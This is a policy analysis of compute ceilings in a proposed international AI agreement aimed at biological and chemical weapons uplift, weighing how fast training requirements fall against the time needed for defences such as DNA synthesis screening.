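The objection about AI systems that do research themselves is harder to answer. Scher expects them to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. The scarcity of able researchers would then offer little protection. A hidden cluster could do the work with hardly any staff, and so with few potential whistleblowers. Scher replies that governments can monitor AI systems far more closely than people without raising the same legal objections. They could screen what models do on monitored chips, allow only approved models to run there, or limit computer code to, say, 5% of a new model's training data to keep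 it from becoming a good researcher. These measures would not affect a capable model that someone has already published and that runs on unmonitored chips. If such models exist when the agreement starts, limits on human researchers will slow progress much less than calculated above.

### Whether a weapons treaty needs so broad a ban

Scher and colleagues justify their restrictions by the risk of human extinction. They place new biological weapons among the dangers that humanity could probably survive, and they accept that bans are not usually the best way to handle a dangerous technology. Their justification therefore doesn't cover a treaty against weapons uplift alone, and the separate case for such a treaty would be weak. The treaty would hold back cheaper AI in every field to delay one capability by some years. The best trial so far, of 2025 models, did not establish that those models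 help novices complete the laboratory work.

The parties could set narrower limits aimed at biology, banning training sets about growing dangerous pathogens, exercises that reward a model for solving practical problems in working with them, and new methods for training biological models on pathogen data. Scientists have accepted similar limits before. After the 1975 Asilomar conference, voluntary guidelines ruled out a few especially dangerous genetic experiments, including some with DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, while the rest of the field continued. MIRI's draft would need rewriting to include such limits, because it expressly leaves research such as drug discovery unrestricted, and many of these methods would appear there.

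Such limits would have few drawbacks, but they would not prevent most of the fall in compute requirements. If troubleshooting skill does behave like general reasoning, better general methods would keep reducing the compute needed to train it. The limits would do most to slow specialised biological models, which depend on particular data.

A review of publications would fall between the two. Before publication, authorities could ask to see only the general results that sharply cut the cost of small training runs. Companies could keep using the methods in medicine and industry. Universities would bear most of the burden, since their researchers depend on publishing. The gain would be modest. Scher thinks outsiders may be only several months behind the leading companies' secret methods. With the requirement falling tenfold a year, a six-month lag keeps the requirement using public methods about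 three times higher than it would otherwise be.

If weapons are the only concern, the limits on biological methods and a light review of exceptional results seem worthwhile, but a general research ban does not. Drafters who adopt only those two measures should set the training ceiling on the assumption that the compute requirement will keep falling at close to its full rate.

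## Using the ceiling to gain time for defences

If the compute requirement keeps falling at close to its full rate, governments can enforce a ceiling against weapons uplift for only a few years. The case for a ceiling then depends on what people do with those years. Heim and Pilz suggest in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that governments may sometimes want to limit irresponsible actors' access to compute to "buy time" to prepare for dangerous capabilities to spread.

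Scharre (2024), in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, similarly concluded from cost projections that restricting compute would slow the spread of capabilities without stopping it. He estimated that the cost of training a model to a given level was falling about a thousandfold every five years, counting improvements in both chips and software. He expected even developers who could not buy better chips to match the leading models within two or three years.

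### Leaders and followers

Pilz, Heim and Brown set out how a capability spreads in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. In their model, a developer spends *i* dollars on training and gets a model with performance

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where f_h converts dollars into operations and depends on the chips of the day, and f_a converts operations into performance and depends on the software of the day. Both functions improve over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given performance costs less, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys higher performance, so the biggest spenders improve too.

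The biggest spenders therefore usually reach a new capability first, including a dangerous one, followed by smaller companies and eventually individuals. Pilz, Heim and Brown use the term "critical period" for the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible people. They want leading developers to test their models and warn governments, which could then restrict laboratory equipment, screen DNA orders or commission other defences before the period ends.

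The simple model assumes that everyone gets each improvement at once, that budgets stay constant and that people can use only the AI models they train themselves. In practice, leaders increase their spending and keep some methods secret, which lengthens the critical period. Publishing a model's parameters ends that period immediately, and a leak can too. Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company offered it to researchers on request (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, 2024). Leaders may also miss a danger if they test carelessly, and some dangers may first appear elsewhere. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, so a small group could be first with a specialised biological model.

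### What a ceiling does to the warning

A ceiling holds back the developers who would otherwise give the warning. The table shows when different developers could train a dangerous model, assuming that training one takes 10^25 FLOP at the start, that this requirement falls tenfold a year, and that nobody publishes or steals such a model.

| Rule | Largest developers | Developers with 10^23 FLOP | Owners of ordinary hardware (10^22 FLOP) |
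|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | At once | 2 years | 3 years |
| Ceiling fixed at 10^24 FLOP | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| Ceiling starting at 10^24 FLOP and falling tenfold a year | Never lawfully | Never lawfully | 3 years, unlawfully |

Without a ceiling, governments have two years' notice before mid-sized developers catch up and three years' notice before owners of ordinary hardware do. The fixed ceiling shortens both periods by a year. Under the falling ceiling, if all the larger developers obey, the first dangerous model comes from someone nobody monitors, so governments get no notice.

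Pilz, Heim and Brown describe a similar effect when performance nears a technical limit. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so leading developers have little left to gain and everyone else can catch up. A legal ceiling that falls as fast as the compute needed for a given level of performance also keeps the best lawful performance constant.

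In the table, owners of ordinary hardware wait three years under every rule. A ceiling delays them only through effects that the table leaves out, the largest of which is probably preventing the publication of dangerous models. Suppose that, without a ceiling, somebody would publish a dangerous model a year after the first company trained one. With a ceiling, owners of ordinary hardware would have to train their own, which by the earlier calculation takes 2.3 to 6.3 years, so the ceiling would gain 1.3 to 5.3 years. It might gain somewhat more if it also slowed research or left small developers without a stronger model to distill, but it would gain little if a dangerous model were already public.

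Losing the warning is therefore a drawback, but it can be worth accepting. Testers could recover part of the warning by checking whether permitted models reach a lower warning level.

Leaders who obey a ceiling also give up better models they might have used for defence. This would be a heavy loss in computer security, where attackers and defenders look for the same flaws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a competition in which one AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities the organisers had planted in real software, and a defender could use such a system to repair them. Attack and defence are less symmetrical in biology, where Pilz, Heim and Brown warn that even a very capable protein predictor might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent developed with a weaker one. A ceiling aimed at biological weapons therefore gives up less defensive help than one aimed at cyberattacks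 would.

### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls this interval an adaptation buffer. It starts when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and ends when the capability is widely available. She accepts that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier and that some people would attempt them, but she rejects the conclusion that governments must keep capable models out of most people's hands indefinitely.

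Her reason is the falling compute requirement. She compares it to a world in which building a nuclear weapon takes less uranium and less enrichment every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few large facilities, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become both more invasive and less effective.

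Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Limited restrictions can delay its end, for example by keeping the most capable models private for a while before anyone releases an open equivalent. Better forecasting can make it start earlier. A compute ceiling helps delay the end but may make forecasting harder, because testers learn less about what is coming if nobody trains stronger models.

For biology that loss may not matter much. Toner thinks the buffer has already begun, because people can foresee models that help novices make known pathogens. She cites OpenAI's statement that its Deep Research system was close to giving novices meaningful help. A forecast like this can justify starting work on defences even though the 2025 laboratory trial found no significant uplift. Toner's argument favours a ceiling that covers large data centres for a few years and counts against one that governments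 try to enforce in people's homes.

Bernardi and colleagues make the general case for preparing. They distinguish adaptation, which reduces the harm once a capability has spread, from measures that change which AI capabilities exist or who can get them. As training gets cheaper, those measures have to cover more and more small developers, and they also block good uses. Removing virology from a model might hinder a terrorist, but it would also hinder students and medical researchers.

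"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" sorts adaptation by the point at which it interrupts the harm. Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or more expensive to attempt, defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. The paper's examples are elections, cyberterrorism and loss of control over AI, but the scheme also fits weapons. Screening DNA orders and controlling the ingredients of chemical weapons would count as avoidance. Protective equipment and early detection would be defences, because they could stop a release from becoming an epidemic. Treatments would be a remedy, because they would reduce deaths.

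### DNA screening

Laboratories commonly order DNA from companies that make it to a specified sequence. Companies that screen orders compare each requested sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, check the customer, and then fill, delay or refuse the order. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes this step as the point where a digital design becomes a physical molecule, however the customer arrived at the design.

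A physical bottleneck also made nuclear controls workable. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that governments could enforce limits on nuclear weapons, at enormous cost, because the weapons depend on enriched uranium. DNA is much harder to control than uranium, but governments can still restrict its supply after knowledge of how to make biological weapons has spread.

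The United States has taken a long time to establish rules for screening nucleic acid orders. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces them to voluntary guidance issued in 2010 and revised in 2023. In April 2024 the White House made buying from companies that screen a condition of federal funding for the life sciences, according to a notice from ASPR, a federal health agency (*2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later, Senator Ossoff (2026) wrote to the White House science office that it was still unclear whether a new version existed.

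The replacement came on 5 November 2026, eighteen months after the order. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on a report in *Science*, federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from approved suppliers, who must verify their customers and screen orders. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, so it should apply in full by October 2027, about 17 years after the first guidance.

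Specialists welcomed the policy but pointed to gaps. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told *Science* that some key terms were vague and that the rules covered only people with federal funding. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the rules did not cover the many DNA-making machines already in laboratories; the policy only encourages schemes to buy them back or trade them in. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubted whether the agency in charge would get enough money to do the work in time.

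Congress could extend the screening duty beyond federal grantees, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urges. The National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) describes a bill introduced in January 2026 that would require gene-synthesis companies to screen orders and customers. Even that would leave foreign suppliers uncovered. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* says China has about 34% of the world's DNA-synthesis companies and warns that a single lax supplier could defeat the system.

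Trade may spread American screening rules to other countries. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects foreign companies to adopt screening if they need it to sell in the United States, and describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand.

The biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio gives the most concrete timetable. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) aim for more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want policies and disclosures to leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through, since some would still have weak checks or none. Legitimate buyers should face little extra cost or delay.

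Screening also has to keep up with AI. Much screening software looks for similarity to known dangerous sequences. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that AI-assisted design can produce a sequence that has a known harmful function but differs too much from the original for such software to recognise. Screening would therefore need continuous maintenance after the 2030 targets are met.

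### Other defences, and the time available

To prepare for a biological attack, Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring, and developing treatments and vaccines that work against many pathogens. She stresses that she is not a biosecurity expert and offers these suggestions as a sketch.

Lead times for defences vary widely. Governments can buy masks within months. The first COVID-19 vaccines reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, but that speed depended on many years of earlier research. Nobody can say when a universal influenza vaccine, one of Toner's examples, will be ready.

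The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, already provides a control system for chemical weapons. It lists toxic chemicals and their precursors, the ingredients for making them, and requires its members to declare and restrict them. Amending the lists is slow. Members first amended them in November 2019, twenty months after the nerve-agent attack in Salisbury, England, and the change took effect in June 2020. Many precursors also have large industrial uses, so they cannot simply be banned.

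Suppose a model first reaches the target level in late 2026 and nobody publishes it. If the compute requirement then falls by a factor of 10 each year, it would come within reach of ordinary hardware in late 2029. With an annual factor of 20 this would happen in early 2029, and with a factor of 3 in early 2033. The 2030 screening targets fall between those dates. If a model had already reached the level in mid-2025, the earliest of these dates would be late 2027, about when the new American policy applies in full.

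So a ceiling could plausibly last long enough for governments to complete a defence whose tools already exist, such as DNA screening, but probably not one that still needs a scientific breakthrough. The years it gains would begin only once the treaty was in force, and governments could waste them, as the eighteen months spent on a 90-day task suggest.

### How defences move the target level

Heim and Koessler noted that better defences could let a compute threshold fall more slowly. If the materials for a weapon are harder to get, a model may need to be more capable to make a real difference, which would raise both the target capability level and the compute needed to reach it.

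If a new defence means that only a model trained with *D* times as much compute would be equally dangerous, it gains

ln D / ln a

years. With *D* and the annual reduction factor *a* both at 10, that is one year. Software progress then resumes its work. To slow the ceiling permanently, defences have to keep improving. If they raise the requirement by a factor of *d* every year, the net annual reduction factor is *a* / *d*. With *a* at 10 and *d* at 3, the requirement would fall by a factor of 3.3 a year and take 5.7 years to fall a thousandfold, instead of 3. The ceiling could stop falling if *d* caught up with *a*.

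Nobody has measured *D* or *d* for any defence, and some defences may not fit the formula. If a person cannot obtain an essential material at all, a more capable model may be no more useful than a weak one, and the ceiling would then add no protection against that route. More often, a better model might help its user get around the obstacle, so the defence would only delay the danger.

The protection also has to hold nearly everywhere, because an epidemic can start in one country and spread to all the others. A worldwide ceiling must therefore reflect the defences of the least protected places. Drafters could let the technical body slow the reductions once a defence has passed realistic tests across the main supplying countries. A new law should not be enough to justify this, since the American rules changed several times before the present policy existed.

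### Whether knowledge is the main obstacle

Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, doubts that an agreement on AI would address the real difficulty. He wrote in August 2026, after American researchers used AI to design new viruses that infect bacteria and the news prompted calls for a treaty. In his view, biological weapons are "easy to create, but hard to use" because they behave unpredictably and may infect the attacker. AI can make a design more sophisticated, but it doesn't change the problems of using a weapon or the reasons not to use one.

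He also thinks a treaty is unlikely. The parties would need to share a sense of the danger, as the United States and the Soviet Union did after the Cuban missile crisis, and he sees no such shared sense with China or Russia. He writes that China has a record of proposing arms-control thresholds that cover American weapons but not its own. He would rather ask what existing agreements need, beginning with the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention.

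He counts only two uses of biological weapons, in a salad bar and a subway car, and omits Japan's attacks on China during the Second World War and the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States. His phrase "easy to create" also fits badly with the 2025 trial, in which few novices completed the core tasks. The fear of infecting one's own side restrains a government more than it restrains someone who wants to kill indiscriminately.

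His main point could still be right. If most would-be attackers fail for reasons that better advice can't fix, uplift is smaller than written tests suggest, and money spent on a ceiling would do more good elsewhere. Other specialists put more weight on knowledge. At a workshop held by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), several participants emphasised that language models can make biological knowledge and problem-solving available to more people, including malicious ones. Others were more worried about specialised tools that could make experts more capable.

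Both worries are reasons to strengthen defences, which work against people whether they learned from a book or a model. These defences may come too late. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood. Defences against AI also need shared awareness, capable institutions and international coordination. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short, or the necessary changes too hard, to prevent attacks that cause huge damage. Pilz, Heim and Brown say that compute oversight and defences might both prove inadequate, in which case governments may need moratoria on specific areas of research.

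Governments can start strengthening defences before a ceiling is in place. In an open letter in June 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies and many biosecurity specialists asked the United States to make DNA screening compulsory. ChinaTalk recommends putting screening on the agenda of the American–Chinese talks on AI, because it is narrow, fairly easy to verify and almost free for AI developers. It should therefore be easier to agree on than a limit on training. If the two governments agreed on screening, a ceiling would mainly serve to give more time for slower defences, such as broad-spectrum vaccines, which are the least likely to be ready before the ceiling fails.
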